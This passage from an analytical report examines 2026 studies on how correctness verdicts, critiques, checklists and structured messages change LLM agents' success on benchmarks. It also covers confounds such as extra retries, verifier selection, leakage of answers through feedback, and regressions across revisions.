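The 4-point difference on TerminalBench is not significant, although it is larger than the significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro. The published figures suggest that the feedback arm gained more on TerminalBench because it started lower. With feedback, 65.8% of runs ended in a correct answer, and the average over both arms was 65.7%, so the arm without feedback must have ended at about 65.6%. Subtracting the gains puts the first submissions at about 53% with feedback and 57% without it. No agent had received any feedback at that point, so this gap is presumably due to chance. The same calculation for Humanity's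 Last Exam gives nearly equal starting points, and final scores of about 49.5% with feedback and 34% without it.

This is a general problem with comparing gains between arms, because each arm has its own first submissions, while the equation above has a single $S_1$. It's safer to compare final scores or to give both arms the same first answer.

The three results without a significant effect are not equally informative. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, and its interval includes sizeable effects in either direction. The regression also lets the effect of feedback vary with the age of the model, so the ratios apply to whichever model generation is coded as zero. McFadyen and colleagues describe a scale from oldest to newest, so the ratios may describe the oldest models rather than the average one. The effect seemed to grow with newer models on FrontierMath, although the interval for that trend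 just includes zero, and it shrank with newer models on SWE-Bench Pro.

Both arms had the same cap on submissions, but agents rarely came near it, so the number of tries could still differ. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because a judging model had found three equivalent submissions in a row. The agent had typically settled on an answer and kept resubmitting it. An agent told that its answer is wrong has a reason to look for another. Among runs that eventually succeeded, those with feedback took somewhat more submissions, which McFadyen and colleagues interpret as a sign that feedback keeps the search going rather than shortening it.

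The 15.9 points probably include the effect of extra tries that the feedback prompted. That effect is a benefit for anyone deciding whether to provide feedback, but it doesn't show that an agent learns much from each message. An agent told to keep submitting different answers might have gained some of the same points without feedback. This explanation is consistent with the results on Humanity's Last Exam, where success rose by 15.5 points with feedback and by 8.3 without as the budget rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million.

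McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten separate runs using the same total number of tokens. With the separate runs, the share of tasks solved rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Starting afresh evidently helps a lot on questions that need no tools or files. On tasks where the agent has to build something over many steps, a tenth of the token budget may not be enough to get far.

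These ten runs aren't a clean first arm, though, because they come from both feedback conditions and each could contain several submissions. The first submissions of a model's ten runs on a task should give a cleaner estimate, because they are independent tries made before any feedback.

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where users are also least likely to have it. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where outside checks already exist, such as running code or checking a formal proof, and less so for open-ended expert reasoning. Someone who asks an obscure question about ancient languages, for example, usually has no answer key. The six models are also several generations old. The newer ones tended to gain less from resubmitting on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because they solved more at the first submission, and the gain may divide differently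 between feedback and another try for current models.

### The verifier selects the answer even without feedback

In the arm without feedback, the agent doesn't see the verifier's messages, but the verifier still determines the score. Suppose an agent submits six different answers to an exam question and the fourth is right. The agent doesn't know this and may have replaced the fourth answer with a worse one. The run still counts as solved because the verifier checks all six. A user without a verifier would have no way to tell which answer was right.

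The retry gain in the table is therefore partly a selection gain. Scoring the last submission instead would remove this help. On the four benchmarks with pass-or-fail scoring, the change makes no difference to the feedback arm, since a successful run ends on its first correct answer. It can only lower the score of the other arm. Writing $R_K^{\text{any}}$ and $R_K^{\text{last}}$ for that arm's score under the two rules,

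$$F_K-R_K^{\text{last}}=(F_K-R_K^{\text{any}})+(R_K^{\text{any}}-R_K^{\text{last}}).$$

The feedback gain increases by exactly as much as the retry gain decreases. The first term on the right measures how much feedback helps the search, and the second measures the value of knowing when to stop. Any correct submission should count when the question is whether an agent can produce a right answer at all, but the last submission is the better measure for a user who will take whatever the agent hands over at the end.

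McFadyen and colleagues also tried scoring the first or last submission instead in the arm without feedback, but report the results only in words. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they found them. This must refer to the last submission, because first submissions there scored 12.7 points lower. The retry gain on SWE-Bench Pro therefore looks like real self-correction that would benefit a user, while much of the equally large gain on HealthBench may depend on a verifier picking the best version. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a user may not need a perfect verifier.

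Another problem with HealthBench is that its verifier is a fairly small language model. On answers where two stronger judges roughly agreed, its scores were close to theirs on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions. Errors do cancel in an average, but keeping only the highest score favors answers whose errors are positive. If three equally good answers had independent errors of this size, the highest score would be about 0.20 too high on average. The errors tend to cluster on particular conversations, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but it affects both arms and makes the HealthBench gains hard to trust. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam did much better. In a check, it wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so false passes can't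 explain the large effect there.

### Giving both arms the same flawed answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model revise each flawed answer once with a user's feedback and once without, so that both revisions started from the same answer. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had another model write four flawed versions of each, 2,000 in total. Each version reversed cause and effect, left out an essential detail, swapped one name for another, or inverted a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes everyone. They also collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer.

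| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

Every answer starts with the problem unfixed, so the first column is the gain from retrying, and the difference between the columns is the gain from feedback. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, found most of the inserted errors when asked only to improve the answer, so feedback added 9 points. Feedback added 35 points for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

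The 86.3% probably overstates how well an agent corrects itself. The model was correcting inserted errors rather than its own misunderstandings, and an agent that has just misunderstood a task is likely to misunderstand it again on rereading. Gemini 3 Flash had also inserted the errors itself, and it may be good at spotting the kind of error it produces. The results from real conversations don't depend on inserted errors, but their measurement is less reliable. When a human annotator checked the judge's decisions about whether an issue had been fixed, agreement beyond chance was 0.81 for inserted errors (where 1 is perfect) but only 0.24 for real conversations.

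The choice of verifier can also hide a gain from feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a strong model compare the two revisions and pick the better one, without telling it what the error was. For the larger model's revisions of inserted errors, the judge preferred the version made without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one made with feedback 27.2%, with ties in the rest. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because both versions had often fixed the error. But even when only the version with feedback had fixed it, the judge picked that version just 54.6% of the time for inserted errors and 34% for real conversations. An evaluator relying on this kind of comparison could conclude that feedback has no effect, or even does harm, when it was fixing errors that the judge missed.

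### Removing the verifier from algorithm rediscovery

The next experiment complicates the idea that gains from feedback come from the information in it. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained small models to stop recalling a famous algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and then gave them programming problems that call for it. When a submission failed its tests, a second model, the verifier, wrote a diagnosis, and the first model tried again. By default, the verifier was a copy of the first model, so it couldn't recall the algorithm either.

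For one model with 4 billion parameters, they also ran the experiment without a verifier and with a stronger one. Each algorithm got 128 trials:

| Verifier | Successful trials | Algorithms recovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 10 of 20 |
| Copy of the same model | 30.1% | 10 of 20 |
| Stronger model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 36.6% | 10 of 20 |

A diagnosis from a copy of the model raised success by nearly 10 points, although the copy had no information that the model lacked. The diagnosis seems to have helped partly by keeping the model working on the problem. Without a verifier, the model's outputs became shorter and contained fewer new ideas from round to round. Sometimes it gave up or attributed its failures to the testing environment. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse", and found that either verifier kept the model working for longer. Some of the apparent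 gain from feedback may therefore come from receiving a message that keeps the agent trying, regardless of the message's content.

This control evidently reveals that an answer has failed, rather than only confirming receipt, since the model attributes the failure to the testing environment. The experiment therefore compares a diagnosis with a bare report of failure. The stronger verifier may also have retained the missing algorithm, since it hadn't been trained to forget it. Even so, its feedback didn't help the model recover any additional algorithm. Both verifiers made success more frequent on problems that the model could sometimes solve without them. The experiment used one small model and counted an algorithm as recovered after a single success in 128 trials, so the result may not carry over to stronger agents.

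### Too few tasks on SWE-bench Lite

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) comes closest to the three-arm design. An agent had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 reported bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from real software projects. In later rounds, one arm gave the agent nothing from its previous attempt, another gave it the code change it had made, and the third gave it both that change and the tests that still failed. Two Claude models each ran five times per task in each arm, for 1,650 runs in all. The study counts a task as solved if at least 60% of its tests pass.

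| | Nothing | Previous change | Previous change and failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 47% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet | 85% | 85% | 89% |

The order is what one would expect if feedback helps, but with only 55 tasks the differences are far too small to distinguish from chance. The test for an effect of feedback type gave p = 0.61. Its statistical power was 11%, so it would detect a small real effect only about one time in nine. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimate that they would need seven to nine times as many tasks to reach the usual 80% power, and they don't treat the result as evidence that feedback has no effect. Haiku's order also reversed under the stricter rule that every test must pass, which is another reason to treat these differences as noise. It solved 38% of tasks when it saw nothing and 29% when it saw the failing tests.

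In the middle arm, an agent that got another round could also in principle infer that its previous change had failed, because the harness stopped once a task passed. A larger version of the experiment would need to continue after success to prevent this. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues already propose doing so, but to measure how the gain changes from round to round.

### First answers against assisted final answers

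The most common comparison omits the control. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) asked five models to prove, for each of 200 pairs of programs, that the two programs always behave the same way. An automatic checker accepted 56.4% of the first proofs. With feedback from the checker, the share rose to 79.7%, and every model improved.

That help had several parts. A model whose proof the software couldn't read got up to three chances to correct the format. The model then filled in steps it had left as assumptions, received a list of the problems the checker had found, and could rewrite the whole proof up to twice. The best of up to three proofs counted. No group of models wrote three proofs without feedback, so it's impossible to tell how much of the 23-point gain came from retries and how much from feedback.

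Retrying without feedback might well have produced a substantial gain. Of the 436 first proofs that failed, 170 were unreadable to the checker, and the models eventually produced an accepted proof in 126 of those cases. A second attempt might have fixed many of them without any diagnosis. Opus 5.5 improved the most, from 54.5% to 97.5%, and 58 of its 200 first responses were malformed. But the models also eventually succeeded in 125 of the 159 cases where the first proof was readable and aimed at the right conclusion but contained an invalid step. The checker's report probably mattered more in those cases, because it identified the failed step.

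The net gain of 233 accepted proofs also includes losses. Across all types of failure, 303 proofs went from rejected to accepted, so about 70 proofs that the checker would have accepted at first must have ended up rejected. One likely cause, which Wang and colleagues mention, is that filling in the assumed steps can introduce new errors before the checker sees the revised proof.

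## What each kind of feedback tells the agent

The proof checker identified the step that had failed, whereas most agents in the AI Security Institute's study learned only whether an answer was correct. A gain measured with one kind of feedback doesn't predict the gain from the other.

Suppose the shop's agent submits a report that meets every requirement except D, because the dates still have the day first. The harness could report this failure in at least seven ways, listed roughly from least to most revealing.

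| Kind of message | What the agent receives | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | "Your report has been saved." | nothing about correctness |
| Binary verdict | "The report failed." | at least one requirement is unmet |
| Numeric score | "80 out of 100." | one of the five is unmet |
| Per-criterion verdicts | "A, B, C and E passed. D failed." | the unmet requirement is D |
| Failed test with expected output | "Row 1: expected 2026-03-17, found 17/03/2026." | the right value for one row, and probably the format |
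| Hint about the cause | "The dates still have the day first, as in the source records." | why D failed |
| Critique by a model that has read the rubric | "The totals are right, but the dates must take the form year-month-day. Convert the column before you save the file." | the requirement and the repair |

The order isn't strict, since a critic can write something vague and a failed test can show the exact answer. How much an agent learns from a message also depends on what it already knows. An agent that has the list of five requirements can tell from "D failed" which one it missed. An agent that knows only that the shop wanted "a customer report" learns that something labeled D was wrong, but not that the problem involved dates.

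### How much a message can carry

Information theory sets an upper limit for each kind of message. Let $Z$ be whatever the agent doesn't yet know about the requirements and its own errors, $F$ the message, and $H$ the history so far. If the harness chooses $F$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible messages, then

$$I(Z;F\mid H)\le \log_2|\mathcal{M}|,$$

where the left side is the average information, in bits, that the message provides about $Z$. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

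A binary verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. Verdicts on $m$ criteria have $2^m$ possible combinations, so they carry at most $m$ bits, or 5 for the shop. A score that counts the passed criteria has $m+1$ possible values, so for the shop it carries at most 2.6 bits. The score carries less information than the separate verdicts because it is 80 out of 100 whether only D or only E has failed.

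Free-text feedback can carry far more information. When Yen and colleagues showed models their failed tests, each message could include up to two tests, with three fields of up to 300 characters per test. With 95 printable characters to choose from, that allows nearly 12,000 bits. Real messages carry much less, since most strings of characters would never appear in a test report.

A pass/fail verdict can give an agent much less than its maximum of one bit of information. An agent that knows it fails 95% of similar tasks gets only 0.29 bits from a verdict on average, because it could usually have guessed the result.

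The limit of $m$ bits assumes that the agent knows the criteria. If a message quotes a failed criterion, the agent also learns its wording, which may be more useful than the verdict.

### Locating an error or revealing a requirement

*Criterion repair* is the share of the first submission's failed criteria that a later submission satisfies. Yen and colleagues measured it on the CLBench tasks that test domain knowledge, with five models and 30 tasks per model. They compared four conditions, using the later submission that passed the most criteria, and also counted regressions between the first submission and that one.

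| What the agent received | Failed criteria repaired | Passed criteria broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent tries) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| Its earlier answers and a failure verdict | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| A critique written without the rubric | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| A critique written with the rubric | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Telling an agent only that it had failed worked no better than having it start afresh. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −11.5 to +5.8 points, so a small effect in either direction is possible. Models passed between 0 and 7% of these tasks at the first submission, so a failure verdict gave them little information.

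Critiques written without the rubric didn't help on average either, but the results differed by model. Gemini 3 Flash had a higher repair rate with these critiques than with independent tries (42.0% vs. 30.8%), while Opus 4.7 had a lower one (26.0% vs. 37.2%). With only 30 tasks per model, both differences could be noise.

Critiques written with the rubric doubled the repair rate. The critic may have pointed out errors that the agent could have found by rereading its instructions, or it may have revealed requirements that the agent had no way of knowing.

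The rubrics that Yen and colleagues used contain both kinds of requirement. In a task from AdvancedIF, the assistant advises people on side hustles and is told to decline off-topic questions. If it answers a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, a critic who objects is pointing to a rule the assistant already has. In a CLBench task, the assistant coaches women in strength training, and a player on a men's netball team asks for a plan. The rubric requires the assistant to refuse and explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. An assistant that says it is refusing because the user plays on a men's team applies the right rule but fails this criterion.

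The clearest example of a revealed requirement is among the 15 coding tasks that Yen and colleagues excluded from their main comparisons. The task is to check several accounts for a negative balance. The tests call a function named any_account_below_zero, but the prompt doesn't include that name. Sonnet 4.6 gave its function a different name and failed. The failed test showed the function call, so Sonnet renamed the function and passed without changing the logic.

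Comparing the two kinds of critique can't separate these explanations, but it suggests the rubric mattered more than the critic's skill. When Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 critiqued their own work with access to the rubric, they repaired 77.1% and 76.1% of the failed criteria. In both cases the critic had the same abilities as the agent, and its main advantage was having read the rubric.

However, these two models also wrote their critiques in a different style with the rubric, giving instructions instead of asking probing questions. For the other three models, both kinds of critique consisted of questions, and repair still rose from 31–44% to 70–75%.

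### Showing the checklist without the verdicts

RefineBench comes closer to separating the two explanations, because Lee and colleagues also showed models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 domains and come from sources such as Korean university essay exams, the California bar exam and Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4.1 graded the answers of 34 models, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item on its checklist.

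They ran the checklist condition with two models. The table gives the percentage of problems passed.

| | First answer | Fifth turn, no help | Fifth turn, checklist shown | Fifth turn, failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

For both models, showing the checklist closed at least two thirds of the gap between revising without help and revising with the failed items named. The effect is even clearer after a single revision, when Llama passed 45.0% with the checklist and 43.2% with the failed items named, and Gemini passed 70.7% and 76.4%. Knowing what the examiners wanted therefore accounts for most of the improvement from the first revision.

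The verdicts on individual items became important after the second turn. Between then and the fifth turn, Gemini gained 5 points with the checklist and 18 when told which items it had failed. Llama gained 3 points with the checklist and 27 when told. A model with the checklist has to judge for itself which items it still fails. It also decides when to stop, so some of the difference may come from stopping too soon.

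Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their answers but can't identify what needs fixing. That may be true, but besides showing a model what to fix, the checklist can give it new information. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist with access to the reference answer, and the researchers then revised it. An item can therefore require a point that the question never mentions, or contain part of the answer. Six experts judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 items appropriate for evaluating an answer, but an item can be appropriate for that purpose even if nobody could have guessed it from the question.

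Lee and colleagues also tried partial guidance, in which the feedback covers only half of the checklist. If a checklist has ten items, the model is told about its failures on five of them and has to work out the rest. Models fixed the items they received feedback on but still struggled with the others. This would happen if the other half contains requirements that the question doesn't state, or if models do only what the feedback asks.

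Models differ greatly in how well they use the same kind of feedback. With feedback that named the failed items, o3-mini rose from 19.5% to 98.2% in five turns. GPT-5 started higher, at 27.5%, but reached only 79.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4% to 30.1%.

### When a bare verdict helps

A binary verdict helped one model a great deal in coding but hardly helped on CLBench. Yen and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 five tries at each task in MBPP Pro. It solved 63.7% of the tasks when it started afresh each time and 80.7% when they told it that its last program had failed, a gain of 17 points. On HumanEval Pro, it gained 26 points. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 10 points on MBPP Pro, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash hardly changed. On the CLBench tasks, the average gain across six models was 1 point.

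Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet can work out on its own why its code failed. The prompt describes both functions, so once an agent knows that its program is wrong, it can trace the program by hand against that description. If an answer has to satisfy 18 requirements, as in one of the CLBench tasks, the agent can't narrow down the failure in the same way. Part of Sonnet's gain may also come from seeing its old program, which it didn't have when it started afresh.

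*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback that gave little more than pass or fail on larger programs. In each of its 56 tasks, an agent builds the server side of an application, such as an online shop, from a written specification and a list of the requests it must handle. Hidden tests, about 140 per task on average, then send requests to the running service, and every test must pass. Normally the agent gets no feedback from these tests. In an additional experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro could run them during development, but the results showed only whether the service had passed and, if not, whether it had failed during the build, startup or testing.

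With this signal the model solved 7 of the 56 tasks, including both of the tasks it solved without it. If the signal had no effect, a split this one-sided (five tasks gained and none lost) would occur about 6% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. It also comes from a single model. Guo and colleagues did not test an agent that could call the tool but got only a receipt, so some of the gain may come from the agent working longer.

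Even so, this is a fairly clean case of feedback that helps without giving anything away. A reviewing model had rejected any new test that the specification didn't support, so the signal shouldn't have revealed any unstated requirements. Each message took one of four values, so it carried at most 2 bits. The agent could learn from the signal that it wasn't finished, but it had to find the fault itself, and it usually couldn't. In one run, after a ninth failure, it wrote that it had done everything it could think of and submitted the service, although it had calls left.

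### What a detailed message should contain

If the harness may send more than a verdict, the evaluator has to decide what to include. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four messages about the same kinds of failure. The agents played 50 small text adventure games and had four attempts at each to write a winning plan of up to four commands.

In one game, the agent planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The basic message reported that the command wasn't allowed in the current state. A longer version added the rejected command and its position in the plan. The other two versions, one in prose and one in named data fields, also listed up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point.

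| Message after a failure | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Error only | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Error with location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| The same with valid commands, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same with valid commands, in named fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The format made almost no difference to success, although agents needed slightly fewer attempts with the named fields. Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid commands. In the chest example, the list included "take spork from type 4 chest", and the agent used that command in its next plan and won.

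Ray and Goyal also found that the location added little, but their experiment wasn't a strong test of this. The basic message gave the number of the failed command, and the agent had its rejected plan in every condition, so the longer message mostly repeated what the agent could already see. In a program with thousands of lines, a location might be much more useful.

The list of commands mainly taught the agents which commands the game accepts. With the basic message, Qwen lost 36 games, 35 of which ended on an invalid command. With the list in prose, it lost 15, and only 2 ended on an invalid command. In the other 13, the plan was valid but didn't win, so the remaining losses were mostly due to poor planning.

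Extra attempts didn't make up for an uninformative message. With the basic message, Qwen won 4 of a subset of 15 games whether it had four attempts or eight. Both models were small. The games needed only two steps, so a list of 12 commands often came close to giving the answer. Most verifiers can't list the valid alternatives, because tasks such as writing a program or an essay have too many acceptable answers.

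Miao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RECODE-H*, extended the range of detail up to the complete solution. Each of the 102 tasks asks an agent to implement a method from a research paper inside the paper's own code base. The agent has up to ten turns, and after each failed turn a language model plays the part of a researcher and writes the feedback. There are five levels:

- **Level 0**: the agent learns that its code failed and that it can read the execution log.
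- **Level 1** adds a brief description of the error.
- **Level 2** adds an explanation of why it occurred.
- **Level 3** adds instructions in words for correcting it.
- **Level 4** adds the reference code.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within ten turns for four of the seven models, along with the mean for all seven, which was calculated for this report.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
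|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4 | 45.1 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8 | 26.5 | 43.1 | 49.0 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| Mean of seven models | 14.6 | 27.0 | 38.2 | 43.3 | 58.5 |

Adding the reference code produced the largest average improvement, and four of the seven models gained most from it. Miao and colleagues conclude that minimal diagnostic signals produce the largest improvements, but this holds only for the other three models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Written instructions on how to correct the error added the least, 5 points on average, when agents already knew why their code had failed.

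Agents could already read the log at level 0, yet adding a brief description at level 1 nearly doubled the average success rate. The description may have directed agents to something they could have found in the log themselves. But the model that wrote the descriptions could see the reference code, so a description could also contain information that wasn't in the log.

At level 4, the agent has the correct code, so the benchmark tests only whether it can fit that code into the surrounding program. Miao and colleagues treat this level as an upper bound, but the models still failed 41% of the tasks on average. A single average over the five levels would combine results for solving a problem with results for copying a given solution.

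### Leakage

Leakage is feedback that reveals more than the evaluator intended. In RECODE-H, for example, lines of the reference code would be leakage in a level 1 description but not at level 4, where agents are supposed to get that code.

A harness can limit leakage by restricting the format of its messages or by instructing whoever writes them. Guo and colleagues' tool returned one of a few fixed messages, so each call could convey only a limited amount of information and none of the tests' wording. An evaluator who wants free-text feedback has to rely on the writer, usually a language model with the answers in its context, not to reveal too much.

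Feedback phrased as questions instead of instructions can still reveal what the grader expects. In one CLBench run, Yen and colleagues' critic generated a question about whether the agent's labels stayed "consistent with the expected three-level scheme". This told the agent that the grader expected three levels, if it didn't already know.

Rontogiannis and colleagues asked the interviewer, the model that wrote their hints, to give minimal help and raise exactly one concrete issue per hint. The sample hint that gives the dataset's exact name breaks both rules, because the name is more than minimal help and the hint raises a second issue by asking for comments in the code. It also refers the agent to "the reference solution", which the agent can't see.

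The results are consistent with this kind of leakage. Every model improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that the models often didn't know where to find recent or obscure datasets, and that hints based on the reference solution resolved this. When a hint gives a model the name of a dataset, the model's later success is weak evidence that it can correct its own mistakes.

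Experts gave 100 of the hints an average of 4.32 out of 5 for relevance and usefulness, but those ratings don't show whether the hints were minimal, because a hint that gives away the answer can be both relevant and useful. The size of the gain also depended on which model wrote the hints. With GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer, o4-mini started poorly in some categories and finished ahead of all the other models. With GPT-4o-mini as the interviewer, most models barely improved. Rontogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that overly specific hints may reveal solutions and that vague ones may not help.

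*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. A judging model marks each report against a rubric written by experts. Telling the agent which criteria it had failed would produce requests such as "add a discussion of X". To avoid this, the researchers used *process-level feedback*, which describes weaknesses in how the agent did its research, such as shallow coverage of a subtopic or reliance on the wrong type of source.

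To write this feedback, a language model first groups the passed and failed criteria by topic and looks for patterns. For example, if a report passes a broad criterion but fails the detailed ones under it, the agent probably covered that topic too thinly. The model then writes a short message about two or three themes. Under its instructions, it may not restate the rubric's answers or the judge's explanations. It may recommend official sources but may not name a particular document.

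Sabharwal and colleagues also had agents revise the same first reports after a fixed message that contained no diagnosis. The table shows average scores on 50 tasks.

| | First report | Revised without a diagnosis | Revised with process-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 |

The feedback gain, which is the difference between the last two columns, is 9 to 13 points. Criterion repair rose from 15–26% without a diagnosis to 35–40% with one.

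Two of the tasks show the restriction working as intended. In one, an agent wrote a general survey of deepfake detection and received feedback to base its regulation section on the texts of the laws. The revised report cited the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and the date by which companies must comply, and the score rose from 50 to 79. In the other, a financial task, an agent received advice to use a company's quarterly filings. The message didn't include the figures, so the agent had to find them itself. It failed to find one of the key figures, and its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

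The average results are less conclusive. With feedback, GPT-4.1 repaired 62% of the failed criteria on breadth and depth of analysis but only 29% of those on factual accuracy, and the difference was similar for the other two models. To meet a factual criterion, the agent must find a specific fact, but to meet one on breadth, it may only need to add a comparison or a subtopic. Advice to compare two methods more systematically can come close to paraphrasing such a criterion, even if it quotes none of it. Researchers could check this by showing the feedback messages to a model that has never seen the rubric and asking it to reconstruct the failed criteria.

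Sabharwal and colleagues leave a direct comparison between their messages and feedback on individual criteria to future work. They point out that it wouldn't be straightforward, because their messages draw on passed criteria as well as failed ones. Until someone makes that comparison, it's unclear how much less an agent improves when the evaluator withholds the criteria.

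## How agents revise after a failed criterion

Even when the feedback on a failed criterion is clear, the agent still has to understand it, find the cause of the failure, make the right change, keep what already passed, and then either stop or go back to an earlier version. Failures at these steps look different in the run's log.

| Step | Sign of failure | How it could look in the shop's report |
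|---|---|---|
| Understand the message | The revision changes something the message never questioned | After "E failed", the agent reformats the dates again |
| Find the cause | The agent edits the relevant part, but the same criterion fails again | It rounds the amounts differently, although the refunds are missing |
| Make the right change | The agent names the fault, but the new submission still contains it | It mentions the refunds in its notes and hands in the same file |
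| Keep what passed | A criterion that passed before now fails | It adds the refunds as extra rows and breaks B and C |
| Stop or restore | The final version is worse than an earlier one | It leaves submission 3 in place, although submission 2 met more criteria |

Only the last two failures happened in the shop's run.

A log can show which step failed without showing why. The agent may have been unable to work out a fix, which is a limit in reasoning. It may have had everything it needed and still failed to follow the feedback, which is a limit in following instructions. Or the feedback may have been vague or wrong. Giving the same feedback to another model, or clearer feedback to the same model, helps distinguish these causes.

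### An audit of 842 revisions

Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether 842 revisions did what the feedback asked. The revisions came from AdvancedIF, the domain-knowledge part of CLBench, and the two coding benchmarks. They gave Opus each answer from before and after the feedback, but not the verifier's verdicts or the name of the model that wrote the answers. Opus judged that 22% of the revisions addressed none of the feedback, 34% addressed some and 44% addressed all.

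A second Claude model labeled a sample of 165 revisions and put 80% of them in the same category as the first model did. Agreement was lowest on CLBench. The category percentages give extra weight to runs that went badly, because an agent that passes on its second attempt contributes one revision, while an agent that fails five times contributes four.

In one example, a side-hustle advisor should have declined an off-topic question about AI and painting. GPT-5.2 answered it and received feedback that this was wrong. In each revision, it kept arguing that AI doesn't make painting irrelevant and changed only the side hustle it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. It failed the same criterion five times. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback, added the refusal in its third attempt and passed in its fourth. This looks like a failure to follow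 instructions, because declining a question takes little reasoning and the feedback was clear enough for another model.

The strength-training coach case is harder to classify. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed five times because it based its refusal on the user's netball team instead of explicitly on gender. That requirement is odd, and the critic on this benchmark phrased its feedback as questions, so the model might well have passed if it had been told directly what was missing.

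### Why addressing everything can still fail

Revisions that addressed none of the feedback almost never passed. Many that addressed all of it also failed, because they no longer met a criterion that an earlier submission had met. This was common on AdvancedIF and CLBench, where an answer has to meet many criteria at once, and less common in coding.

Even a small risk of breaking each criterion adds up. If an answer already meets $n$ criteria and each is still met after a revision with independent probability $s$, the chance that all of them are still met is $s^n$. With 15 criteria and a 98% chance for each, that is 74%, so about a quarter of revisions would fail even if they repaired everything the feedback mentioned.

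In one CLBench task, the assistant reviews a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. GPT-5.2 critiqued its own reviews with access to the rubric, and these requirements failed:

| Attempt | Failed requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 |
| 3 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

GPT-5.2 met every requirement at least once, but no attempt met all 18. Its fifth attempt shows how two requirements can conflict. Requirement 4 is to flag damaging generalizations about groups, and requirement 11 is to refrain from fixing content with serious ethical concerns. GPT-5.2 met requirement 4 but failed requirement 11 because it also proposed rewrites where the grader expected it to escalate the problem.

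Some of the changes in results between attempts may come from the grader. The agent met requirement 16, on the labels for each issue, from the fourth attempt onward, but Yen and colleagues note that the grader had become more lenient about those labels. An inconsistent grader can make an agent appear to fix or break something even if the agent changes nothing relevant.

Regressions are also common when the grader is a test suite. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on long chains of coding requests. Breaking something that already worked was the most common type of new failure for nine of the ten models and made up 31% of new failures overall.

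### Resubmitting the same answer

In Yen and colleagues' coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of its previous attempt, compared with 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted an unchanged program.

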